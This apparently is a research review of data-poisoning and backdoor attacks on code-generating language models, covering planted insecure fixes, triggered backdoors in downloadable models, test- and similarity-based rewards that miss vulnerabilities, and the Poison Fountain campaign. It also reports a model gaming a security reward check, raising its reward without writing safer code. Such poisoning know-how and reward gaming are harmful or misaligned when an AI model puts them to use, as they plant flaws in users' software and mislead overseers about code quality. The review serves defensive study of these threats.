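Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) used no trigger in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*. Their models turned an English description into a few lines of Python. Each clean training example paired a description with safe code that implemented it. In some pairs, the researchers replaced the safe code with insecure code that did the same job. They kept the description the same, so nothing in it pointed to the swap.

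The training set had only around 700 examples, of which the researchers poisoned 5 to 40, or 0.7% to 5.8%. They trained three models on it: CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which were already pretrained, and an older design that they trained from scratch. They then tested the models on 100 descriptions of tasks that a programmer could easily get wrong, and read every answer themselves to see whether it was insecure.

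| Model | Insecure answers with no poison | With 20 poisoned examples (2.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) | 0% | 33–41% |
| CodeBERT | 0% | 12–33% |
| Older model trained from scratch | 0% | 6–9% |

The ranges cover three groups of flaws. When just under 6% of the training data was poisoned, the highest figure was about 81%. The two pretrained models still wrote code as close to the reference answers as before. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that what makes pretrained models better at generating code also makes them easier to poison.

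The researchers concluded that the type of flaw made no difference to success, but the averages varied. Flaws in encryption and data protection, which often depend on one function name or number, appeared in 28.5% of the relevant answers. Failures to clean up a user's input appeared in 18.9%. The missing permission check in a planted fix is more like the second kind, since the model has to leave something out across several lines. Insecure code does have an advantage in that it tends to be shorter. The safe snippets averaged 31 tokens and the unsafe ones 24, because safe code often includes checks.

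The 3% poison in this design is stronger than it sounds because each insecure example replaced a safe one for the same task. Someone who publishes code can add insecure examples but can't remove other people's safe ones.

### Un-repairing code

The published idea closest to a planted fix comes from one member of the same team, Cristina Improta of the University of Naples Federico II. In *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, Improta (2024) proposed running automatic program repair backwards. A repair model learns from pairs of programs to turn the flawed version into the corrected one. Improta suggested reversing the pairs, so that the model would learn to turn a safe program into a vulnerable one that still does its job. The attacker would then use this "un-repair" model to convert chosen training examples without changing their descriptions.

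The paper's example is a line of C that reads text from a user. The safe version limits how much it reads. The unrepaired version has no limit, so a long enough input overwrites neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take control of the program. Both versions behave identically with ordinary input.

Improta described two positions the attacker might be in. In the stronger one, the attacker can alter less than 3% of a data set and then shares the poisoned data or a model trained on it. In the weaker one, the attacker can't alter anyone's data set, so they publish the insecure examples in public repositories, make the repositories look popular, and rely on a model developer to collect them. Someone planting bug fixes would be in the weaker position, though their examples would take a different form.

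Improta planned to test several programming languages and three kinds of model. The first would be trained from scratch on poisoned data, the second would have poisoned pretraining and clean fine-tuning, and the third would have clean pretraining and poisoned fine-tuning. The second matters most here because it would show whether a flaw learned early survives later training. Improta also planned to set up fake web sources and run a collection program over them to see whether the poison would end up in the collected data.

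*Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* is a position paper with no results. Improta did not report training an un-repair model, poisoning a code model with its output or running the collection test. The paper is evidence that a researcher thought the attack plausible, but not of how often it would work.

Training a model on pairs of programs doesn't guarantee that the poisoned code will follow the rules of the language or still match its description, though Improta wrote that the method would ensure both. The un-repair model might break the program or make a change that looks dangerous but is harmless, so somebody would have to check its output.

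Un-repaired code also differs from a planted fix. It makes a correct program worse, while a planted fix has to solve a real problem and introduce a flaw at the same time. If someone published the un-repairing change as a commit, it would repair nothing, and a maintainer could reasonably ask what it was for. In Improta's scheme, the model would learn to connect a task with insecure code, whereas a model trained on commits learns to connect a bug report with a particular change. Success with Improta's scheme would make success with planted fixes more believable, but wouldn't establish it.

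The experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues cover the simplest part of the proposal, swapping safe code for insecure code while leaving the description unchanged. They took the insecure versions from existing security benchmarks rather than using an un-repair model. The nearest later test, Improta's *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), enlarged the same collection to 1,610 pairs, again prepared by hand, and fine-tuned three models on sets in which 5% to 20% of the examples were poisoned. The paper gives sizes for two of the models, 220 and 226 million parameters. The quality of the generated code barely changed with the amount of poison. The paper tested whether existing methods could pick out the poisoned examples, and none did so reliably. It doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code.

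The un-repair model remains an untested proposal in this line of work. Its most relevant arrangement, poisoned pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning, is also untested for insecure code. Hu and colleagues trained models in that order in 2026, but they planted one fixed command.

### A poisoned model offered for download

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, tested more capable models. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. It solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems on the first try, compared with 5.5% for the clean version of the small CodeGen model in Rubel and colleagues' tests.

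This attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to write a particular flaw, and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, so no poisoned data has to get past a data collector. The trigger is a feature that can already be in the user's code, so nobody has to insert it. Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five flaws, using about 14,000 to 33,000 examples per model, with roughly equal numbers of poisoned and harmless ones.

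They then tested the models on real programs where the flaw could occur. The table shows how often the completed program contained it.

| Flaw | Original model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present | Poisoned model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| Missing input checks | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Command injection | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% |
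| SQL injection | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

These rates, measured on a single try, are much higher than those in the older work. Cross-site scripting, which had been hard to teach small models through poisoning, was the easiest flaw to teach. The obvious reason for the higher rates is full control over training, though the stronger model may also have helped.

Poisoning lowered scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by between 2.5 and 11.6 points across the five models. For the model that omits input checks, the paper's abstract gives a loss of under 5% on HumanEval and a second programming benchmark, but the detailed results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points. Users who compared a poisoned model with the original might notice such a drop, but those who had never tried the original would have less reason to.

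The backdoor was hard to remove. Instructions telling the model to avoid the flaw made almost no difference. On a smaller model, further fine-tuning with 8,000 secure programs lowered the success rate by 12 points for SQL injection and by 1 to 8 points for three other flaws, but did not lower it for missing input checks. A commercial model goes through much more clean training than this after pretraining.

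Tran and colleagues first mixed the poisoned set with more than 100,000 ordinary programs and trained on everything at once. The resulting models behaved much like the originals. The researchers treated this as a setback, but it may be their most interesting result for planted fixes. They blamed the imbalance between poisoned and ordinary examples, and got their high success rates only by controlling the order of training. They also found that fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public projects worked badly, because the code was of poor quality and did too many different things.

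Someone who publishes code controls neither the mix of training data nor its order. This failure is therefore evidence against the idea that a modest number of insecure examples will always teach a model to write insecure code. It also seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. Both results can be right, because sound code counteracts a planted flaw in a way that ordinary text does not counteract gibberish. Tran and colleagues also updated only a small set of added parameters, which may limit what a model learns from rare examples.

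### What each attacker controls

The success rates are hard to compare without knowing what the researchers allowed the attacker to do.

| Study | Training that the attacker poisons | What the attacker is assumed to control |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Main training on public code | Added files in repositories that the developer collects; access to the same or similar training data |
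| Aghakhani and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Some of the files in the fine-tuning set |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Fine-tuning, or training from scratch on a small set | Chosen examples, including the power to replace safe code |
| Yan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Some of the files in the fine-tuning set |
| Rubel and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Some of the files, with knowledge of the victims' code and of how the model divides text into tokens |
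| Improta, proposal only | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Part of a data set, or only public repositories |
| Tran and colleagues | Fine-tuning | The whole process, and the model that users download |

Several of these papers describe an attacker who only uploads files to GitHub, but in the experiments the researchers put the poisoned files in the training set themselves. All of the files therefore reached the model and were among the last things it learned before the test. Aghakhani and colleagues, for example, assume that the developer fine-tunes on public code with little vetting. This may be fair for a small company adapting an open model, but it poorly describes a heavily filtered pipeline such as *Seed-Coder*'s.

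An insecure suggestion also does no harm until somebody accepts it, and Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim will hardly check. The user study in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) gives this assumption some support. Programmers with a poisoned tool that generated whole pieces of code put more insecure code into their work than those with a completion tool or no tool. The study was done before people routinely handed entire tasks to agents.

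### The missing experiment

No experiment in the table put planted commits into the pretraining data of a model at realistic scale, gave the model modern post-training, and then tested for the flaw. Combining the existing results doesn't fill this gap. Schuster and colleagues poisoned the main training data but did no post-training afterward. Hu and colleagues also did clean post-training, but they used web text and a command that a model can copy word for word.

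All the experiments used Python and tested models on finishing a program or writing code from a description. None measured how often a model writes an insecure fix when given a bug report, the situation in which a planted fix would matter most.

The laboratory success rates probably overstate how well an outsider's planted fixes would work. In the experiments, filters removed none of the poisoned examples, the examples came late in training, and the test prompts usually stopped exactly where the model had to choose between safe and unsafe code. On the other hand, current models may learn more from each example than CodeGen did, and a fix that comes with a bug report and a merged pull request gives a model more context than a lone file. It is impossible to say how far these differences offset each other without a direct test.

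Cost is one likely reason for the gap. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to pretrain a capable model at least twice, with and without the planted fixes, and then give both versions the same post-training. They could insert the fixes into a stored copy of the data, as Graf and colleagues did with web comments, so they would not need to deceive any maintainers.

Newer work has mostly moved in other directions. *AKRASIA* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on code models that reason before they answer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a way to find poisoned models and tests it on models fine-tuned on the data that Yan and colleagues released in 2024. Researchers are therefore still testing defences on poison that they inserted by hand at the last stage of training.

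## What later training on bug fixes checks and misses

Developers use real bug fixes again in post-training. They can train the model to imitate a fix, grade the model's own patch by comparing it with the fix, or turn the fix into a task and grade the model's patch with the project's tests. Whether an insecure fix could teach the model its flaw at this stage depends largely on which of these methods they choose.

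### Imitating fixes and successful runs

Singhal and colleagues have their model imitate merged pull requests in mid-training. Before this, another language model checks that each patch matches any linked issue. This removes changes unrelated to the reported problem, but an insecure fix that solves the problem would still pass.

In post-training, models often imitate the work of other AI models. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 tasks from bug reports and other issues in real Python projects. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt such tasks, kept 491 runs whose patches passed the projects' tests, and fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on those runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

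The model in this arrangement doesn't train on the programmer's patch, so it can't learn a flaw directly from that patch. It could still learn an insecure habit from the AI models that produced the runs, because a run only had to pass the tests.

### Marking a patch by its similarity to the merged one

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used merged patches as reference answers for reinforcement learning. The team, mostly at Meta, gave the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 a bug report and the relevant files, and asked it for a patch. The reward was

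*R* = −1, if the answer was in the wrong format

*R* = sim(*p*, *g*), otherwise

where *p* is the model's patch and *g* is the one that the maintainers merged. The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a standard text-comparison tool in Python. The tool doubles the amount of matching text *M* and divides by the combined length of the two patches:

sim(*p*, *g*) = 2*M* / (|*p*| + |*g*|)

Suppose a club's website crashes when a member enters the number of a receipt that doesn't exist. Two programmers each rewrite the function that fetches receipts. Both versions reply "not found" instead of crashing, but only one checks that the receipt belongs to the member who asked for it. The version without the check is 200 characters long, and the safe version has the same 200 characters plus 50 more. Their similarity is

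2 × 200 / (200 + 250) ≈ 0.89

If the maintainers merged the version without the check, a model that reproduced it would score 1, and a model that added the check would score 0.89. If they merged the safe version, the scores would be reversed. The reward favours whatever the maintainers accepted, regardless of what the extra 50 characters do.

Even a gap as small as 0.11 can affect training, because the model made 16 attempts for each bug report and the training method compared each attempt's score with the others. Among otherwise similar attempts, those closest to the merged patch would therefore get the most reinforcement.

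The model probably didn't learn to copy individual patches, though. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that gave credit only for an exact match, and its average stayed near zero to the end of training because real patches vary so much. Training also can't have used most of the fixes in the collection. The team filtered 24 million merged pull requests to about 11 million, mainly by removing automated, empty, trivial and extremely large changes. Training ran for 1,600 steps with 32 problems each, so it covered at most 51,200 problems, or less than 0.5% of the filtered collection.

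The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The evaluation covered bug repair, general coding, mathematics and language, but did not test whether the patches were secure. The researchers acknowledge that their reward compares text rather than meaning and may discourage a model from finding a different solution that works equally well.

Similarity to the developer's patch is an even worse measure for security fixes. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PATCHEVAL*, a benchmark for repairing known vulnerabilities, that a patch can closely resemble the developer's and still leave the vulnerability open, while a very different patch can close it. Developers also often mix security repairs with unrelated edits, and a similarity score counts both equally.

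### Marking a patch with tests

The more common approach is to run the program. Developers of a training set run the project's tests before and after applying a merged fix. Any test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code can then be used to grade other attempts at the same problem. The model writes its own patch and is rewarded if the tests pass.

These collections have grown quickly since Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 20 programming languages. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent about $1.47 million on OpenSWE, a larger Python collection described in *daVinci-Env*.

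| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Minimum for a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | More than 500 stars and 500 pull requests, and about 100 contributors |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 25 stars and 15 closed issues, or 10 stars and 1 closed issue for less common languages |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | About 12,800 | 5 stars |

The popularity threshold fell from 500 stars to 5 in just over a year, because larger collections need more projects. A five-star threshold would exclude few projects that anyone had tried to promote.

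The requirement for working tests is much harder to meet. Badertdinov and colleagues kept 5.5% of about 580,000 candidate tasks. They accepted only merged pull requests that added or changed tests, ran each project's full test suite three times to exclude unstable results, and had three language models judge whether the issue was clear enough. *SWE-Next* (2026) kept 2,308 of 102,582 pairs of old and new code, or 2.2%, by requiring that some tests improve and none get worse. Fixes that meet these rules probably work, but none of the rules covers security flaws.

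A model rewarded for passing tests gets no extra credit for resembling a flawed merged fix, as it would under a similarity reward. The merged fix shows that the tests can be passed. If the tests covered only the reported crash, copying an insecure version of the receipt function would earn the same reward as writing a safe one.

| Test | Patch with the ownership check | Patch without it |
|---|---|---|
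| A member opens their own receipt | Passes | Passes |
| A member enters a number that doesn't exist | Passes | Passes |
| A member enters the number of someone else's receipt, and the site should refuse | Passes | Fails |

A programmer fixing the crash would naturally write the first two tests. The third checks for a problem nobody had reported, and without it the two patches get the same score.

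Some tests don't even fully cover the reported bug. Fu and colleagues describe an issue that required a program to check a full commit identifier, a long string of letters and digits. The test accepted a solution that checked only the first seven characters. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an earlier audit, SWE-Bench+, which found that 31% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench did so because the tests were weak.

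Tests can also penalise cautious code. In an experiment in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model given explicit security requirements failed six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, its code was stricter than the task required. In one case, the code required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1" to register. Training a model on such tests would push it towards writing laxer code.

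### How often working patches are insecure

On tasks chosen for their security risks, code that works is often insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 186 requests for new features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57% of them and secure ones for 11.8%. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using the newer GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's functional standard on 93.0% of the same tasks and its security standard on 28.5%.

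The most recent results show a similar gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that mention only the required functions. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. The agents almost never avoided a weakness that depended on a rule missing from the instructions. The receipt function has this kind of weakness, because the bug report doesn't specify who may see which receipt.

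These percentages would be much too high as estimates for ordinary bug fixes, because the first benchmark consists of tasks on which people had already gone wrong, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) tested more typical work by having Llama 3.3 write patches for about 21,000 issues from SWE-bench. They confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in 131 issues, about 0.6% of the total, compared with 12 vulnerabilities in human developers' patches for the same issues. Four agents tested on a subset of 2,294 issues had similarly low rates. The worst agent added 44 vulnerabilities, but in only 11 issues.

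The true rates are probably higher. Sajadi and colleagues counted a flaw only if at least two of three static analysers flagged the same file and a researcher then confirmed the finding. Static analysers look for known kinds of flaw without running the code, and a missing permission check often leaves no suspicious line for them to find. Sajadi and colleagues also counted flaws in all the patches, including ones that failed the tests and would have earned no reward in training.

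In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,030 runs of seven agent programs on security tasks, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed 170 patches that passed the functional checks but were still insecure. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these, introduced a new flaw in 30.6%, and added a protection that was too weak in 21.2%.

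In one reported case, an agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands through it. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input. A reward based on those tests would have reinforced the insecure patch.

Models also often failed to repair vulnerabilities when that was the whole task. Wei, Zeng and colleagues tested ten language models and three agents on 230 known vulnerabilities, and ran attacks and functional tests against each repair. The best system repaired 53 (23.0%). Between them, the systems repaired 98, but only five were repaired by every system, and most of the successful repairs were simple. These results are from 2025 and newer models have very likely improved, but at the time a developer could not have relied on a model to notice and correct an insecure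 reference patch.

### What reviewers did with AI-written security fixes

Human review could catch what tests miss, and all of these training sets treat a merge as a sign of approval. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable that approval is when an AI agent wrote the fix. From 33,596 AI-written pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars, the researchers selected 675 that concerned security. They ran the static analyser Semgrep on the code before and after each change and found that 104 of the changes (15.4%) added at least one warning. The table combines their results for five coding agents.

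| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Maintainers merged pull requests with new warnings about as readily as those without, and they seldom recorded security as the reason for refusing a pull request. They gave no explanation for 38.8% of refusals. Another 12.3% were closed because nobody had worked on them, and 10.5% were refused because of new bugs or broken interfaces. None of the researchers' 14 categories of reasons is specifically for security flaws.

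A Semgrep warning does not prove that code is vulnerable. More than a third of the 853 warnings concerned text-matching rules that could run very slowly, which is usually less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker into the system. Semgrep also misses some flaws. The study has no comparison group of human-written fixes, and all the pull requests predate August 2025, when agents were weaker. Even so, the next developer to collect merged pull requests could train a model on those 51 changes.

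### Rewards that include security

Post-training could also correct insecure habits, including those learned from planted fixes. It did little to remove the command that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining, but it didn't specifically penalise that command. If a developer added a security check to the reward, training would penalise every insecure patch the check recognised, whatever its origin.

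Le and colleagues tested this with a reward that gave equal weight to function and security:

*r* = 0.5 *r*<sub>func</sub> + 0.5 *r*<sub>sec</sub>

The first part of the reward is the share of functional tests that the code passes. For the second part, the paper compares three kinds of security check: a static analyser, a model trained to score code for security, and its own system, FALCON, which runs prepared attacks on the code and applies fixed rules to decide whether each attack worked. It then reports how often code from small models trained with each reward passed separate tests of both function and security on the first try.

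A 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.1% with the static analyser, 54.5% with the trained scorer and 68.7% with FALCON. Combining FALCON with the scorer or the analyser raised the result to as much as 77.3%. The choice of check made a large difference, even though every model's reward rose steadily. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training with the analyser or the scorer eventually made the code worse on the separate tests while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to satisfy the check without writing safer code.

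Checks that don't run the code were also unreliable when Le and colleagues tested them on examples with known answers. The static analyser CodeQL detected only 33.6% of the insecure examples and wrongly flagged 18.0% of the secure ones. FALCON's fixed rules detected 97.4% and wrongly flagged 2.3%, but they cover a limited list of weaknesses. In training, FALCON gives full security marks whenever it finds no clear violation. This avoids penalising correct code, but it also means the model loses no marks for a flaw that none of FALCON's attacks expose.

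Two other papers include a security check in the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a model to look for the types of flaw that are likely in each task, and uses its output as part of the reward. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) use a static analyser instead, but it found no flaws in any of the code in their small evaluation, so the results can't show whether security improved.

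Training on benchmarks that include security tests could also help, provided the tests are sound. When Wu and colleagues reused an existing collection of vulnerabilities, their experts found that many of its tests checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests for every vulnerability they took from it, so that each security test carried out a real attack. Few of the millions of public fixes come with tests like these, and writing them takes specialist work.

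Security also improved when an agent received feedback while working. On one set of short tasks, the share of GPT-5.4-mini's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6% after up to five rounds of FALCON's attacks and repairs. The gain was much smaller in whole repositories, where GPT-5.4 met the security standard on 25.3% of tasks, up from 20.3%, averaged over three agent programs.

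None of these studies planted insecure bug fixes in post-training data and measured what the model then wrote.

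## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Insecure code has spread through thousands of public projects, and very probably into code models, without anyone planting it. Since the start of 2026, at least one group has been openly trying to corrupt AI training data. Both cases involve real reviewers and data collectors on the internet, though neither involves planted bug fixes.

### A flaw that spread for fifteen years

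In 2010 somebody shared a short piece of JavaScript on GitHub that turned a computer into a simple file server. The program sent visitors the files they requested from a public folder, but it never checked that a requested file was in that folder, so visitors could also fetch private files from elsewhere on the machine. This flaw, called path traversal, is one of those that researchers deliberately taught to code models in the experiments above.

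Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced how the code spread. Programmers warned about the flaw under the original post in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but somebody else replied to the last two warnings that the code was safe. By the end of 2015, the code had reached Mozilla's documentation for web developers and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Mozilla's documentation kept the flaw until 2022, and people have since viewed the Stack Overflow page more than 758,000 times. Several programming courses also taught the code.

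The researchers think the flaw lasted so long because the obvious test misses it. Web browsers tidy up a suspicious address before sending it, so the attack fails when a programmer tries it in a browser, but an attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged. The code was short and public, and several people had correctly identified the problem, but they lost the argument because nobody posted a working demonstration.

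To find out how far the flaw had spread, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files with similar code elements and found candidates in 40,546 projects. A static analyser marked 8,397 samples as vulnerable. They could run 4,489 of these automatically in isolation, and attacked each one, succeeding with 1,756. Most of the successful attacks rated as critical on the standard severity scale.

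The true number is higher. GitHub's search returns only part of what GitHub hosts. Some projects also failed to run automatically, and when the researchers ran the 30 most popular of these by hand, 9 were vulnerable. The count also excludes forks, and the most popular affected project had more than 5,200.

### What the maintainers did

Akhoundali and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a fix for each project. Some early patches fixed the path traversal but displayed the requested address on the page, which can allow cross-site scripting. These patches were very close to planted fixes, though the new flaw was accidental. The researchers then limited the model to a small change that rejected suspicious requests, and tested whether each patched program still worked and withstood the attack. They ended up with 1,600 valid patches, most of which added five lines.

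They didn't report every case, because many of the projects were abandoned or had almost no users, and mass warnings could have alerted attackers.

| Approach | Projects contacted | Projects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to a very popular project | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| Public pull request with a patch | 433 | 50 (12%) |
| Total | 464 | 63 (14%) |

Of the 50 projects fixed after a pull request, 46 accepted the patch and 4 wrote their own. The maintainers of another 24 closed the request without merging it. Two took it for spam, and others said the code was only for testing or development, or that they no longer maintained the project. Most of the remaining projects had not acted on the request.

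The low response leaves known flaws in public code, where the next data collector can find them. But it also suggests that an adversary would struggle to plant fixes, since most maintainers who received a useful, tested security patch from a stranger did not merge it. The same acceptance rate may not apply to an adversary, because the researchers sent hundreds of similar requests from one account, which made the requests look like spam.

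### The same flaw in chatbot answers

The researchers then asked eight chatbots or chatbot versions to write a file server without ready-made libraries. They made each request ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs. According to Cyber Security News, the chatbots included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot, Claude and Gemini.

| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
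| Make that program secure, in the same conversation | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| Write a secure file server, in a new conversation | 56 of 80 (70%) |

GPT-3.5 and one version of Copilot never produced a secure program, even when asked for one. All these chatbots are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better.

Akhoundali and colleagues write that the flaw seems to have "poisoned" several popular models, though nobody intended it to. Akhoundali describes the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" in an account published by Leiden University (2025), where the work was done.

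That explanation is likely, but the test can't prove it. Leaving out a check is also the simplest way to write a file server, so a model might make the mistake without having learned it from these copies. To find out, the researchers would have needed a similar model trained without the copies. They also say it is unclear whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials and forum answers had more influence.

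If the models did learn the flaw from public code, the conditions were unusually favorable. The insecure version was the standard answer to a common question for about fifteen years. It appeared in popular places and in many slightly different forms, so deduplication would remove only some of the copies. A few planted fixes would have none of these advantages.

### Copied answers from Stack Overflow

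An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019), covered many kinds of flaw but used a less exact method. It began with 72,483 pieces of C++ code from Stack Overflow answers linked from files on GitHub. Most were repeated versions of the same code, so exact copies were grouped, and three reviewers examined one example from each of 2,056 groups. They judged 99 of these examples, about 5%, to be vulnerable and traced them to 2,859 GitHub projects.

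The paper also says the 99 examples appear in 2,589 files. There can't be fewer files than projects, so one of the two figures is presumably a misprint.

Neither figure measures how many programs an attacker could break into. The reviewers read the code but did not attack it, and their categories included outdated functions and poor coding practices as well as serious memory errors. They also disagreed often, with an agreement score before discussion of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A larger group settled the disputed cases by majority vote. A link to an answer doesn't show which version of the code the programmer copied.

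But the method misses everyone who copied code without leaving a link. In an earlier survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, about half of the programmers who copied from Stack Overflow said they gave no credit. Verdi and colleagues did not test any language models, so their study supports only the first step, from one flawed example to many public projects. For the next step, from public projects to training data, Jahanshahi and Mockus found thousands of files with known vulnerabilities in a cleaned training corpus.

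### How often models write insecure code anyway

To tell whether planted fixes have affected a model, researchers need to know how often it would have written insecure code without them. That background rate depends heavily on the task and on how the code is checked.

The 2026 results from *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which sets risky tasks and tests the answers with real attacks, include some of the highest rates of insecure code. Wu and colleagues' ranges for six leading agents imply that between 66% and 82% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. Sajadi and colleagues found a much lower rate, about 0.6%, for an older model on ordinary repair tasks, but that figure probably misses many flaws. The rate a typical programmer encounters probably lies between these figures.

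A high background rate makes poisoning difficult to attribute. Suppose a clean model writes a certain flaw in a share *b* of its answers to a certain kind of request, and planted fixes raise that share by *d*. The fraction of flawed answers that the planted fixes caused is then

*d* / (*b* + *d*)

The table assumes that the planted fixes raise the rate of insecure answers by five percentage points. The last column estimates how many answers a tester would need from each model, clean and poisoned, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It uses a common rule of thumb, *n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them.

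| Flawed answers, clean model | Flawed answers, poisoned model | Share caused by planted fixes | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 83% | About 220 |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | About 1,100 |
| 70% | 75% | 7% | About 1,300 |

A developer could easily collect 1,300 answers. Getting a clean model is harder, because it has to match the suspect model in everything except the planted fixes. Outsiders have no such model, and developers could train one only if they already knew which data to leave out. Without it, someone who finds the flaw in 75% of a model's answers cannot tell that an attack added 5 of those percentage points.

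An adversary also has less to gain from planting fixes when models often write insecure code anyway. Chatbots already wrote a vulnerable file server 95% of the time, so planted fixes could have raised that rate by at most five percentage points. Someone who wanted to exploit such servers could instead have looked for existing ones, as Akhoundali and colleagues did for legitimate reasons.

The relevant rate is how often a model already writes one particular flaw in one kind of task. A model that writes plenty of insecure code may still almost never make a certain mistake, so an adversary would have more to gain by planting it. But the experiments by Rubel and colleagues suggest that the easiest flaws to plant are common ones, which models often write anyway.

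### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the clearest known attempt to put bad code into AI training data. It became widely known in January 2026, when the news site Futurism described it as a call for website owners to feed a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data" to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Its organisers say they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the poisoned data includes code with subtle errors. The group also claims that some of its members work at large AI companies.

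Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 for invented or misused programming functions, false facts and broken logic, and found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. The checkers agreed with one another almost perfectly, but the ratings from six language models given the same instructions matched theirs much less closely, so developers could not simply have relied on those models to find the errors.

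The researchers did not count security vulnerabilities. Some of the broken logic may be insecure, but Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, not to teach them a particular flaw. Because 98% of the 2,000 responses were different from one another, a model trained on them would see many unrelated mistakes, whereas the backdoor experiments repeated one behaviour hundreds of times. How much a model worsens overall depends mainly on the share of its training data that is poisoned, so the project would need a very large amount of text to have much effect on a big model.

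So far there is little sign of that. The researchers searched Common Crawl, the public web archive, for January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, 10 of them code. All came from the developer's own server. The researchers also knew of one independent website passing on the material, but Common Crawl had no record of that site.

These figures could badly understate the project's reach. The search covered only web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, so it would miss a website owner who took part without disclosing it. AI companies also run their own crawlers and, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out, do not publish what these crawlers fetch or store. The service generates a new document for each visitor, so nobody can search a training set for a known list of its documents.

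The project's following seems small. In Poison Fountain's Reddit forum, the developer had written more than half of the posts with a known author. The researchers also looked for actions against AI in 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Of the 3,312 posts that described one, only 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. That count excludes most posts about Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt image models, because the researchers classed it separately.

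Filters would not necessarily remove the code if it reached a training collection. When the researchers ran it through a reconstruction of the rules that Lozhkov and colleagues used for StarCoder 2, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Defects were almost as common in the code that passed (65.2%) as in the whole sample. The published recipes suggest that such filters check the form of code and not whether it is correct, and this result confirms it with real adversarial code.

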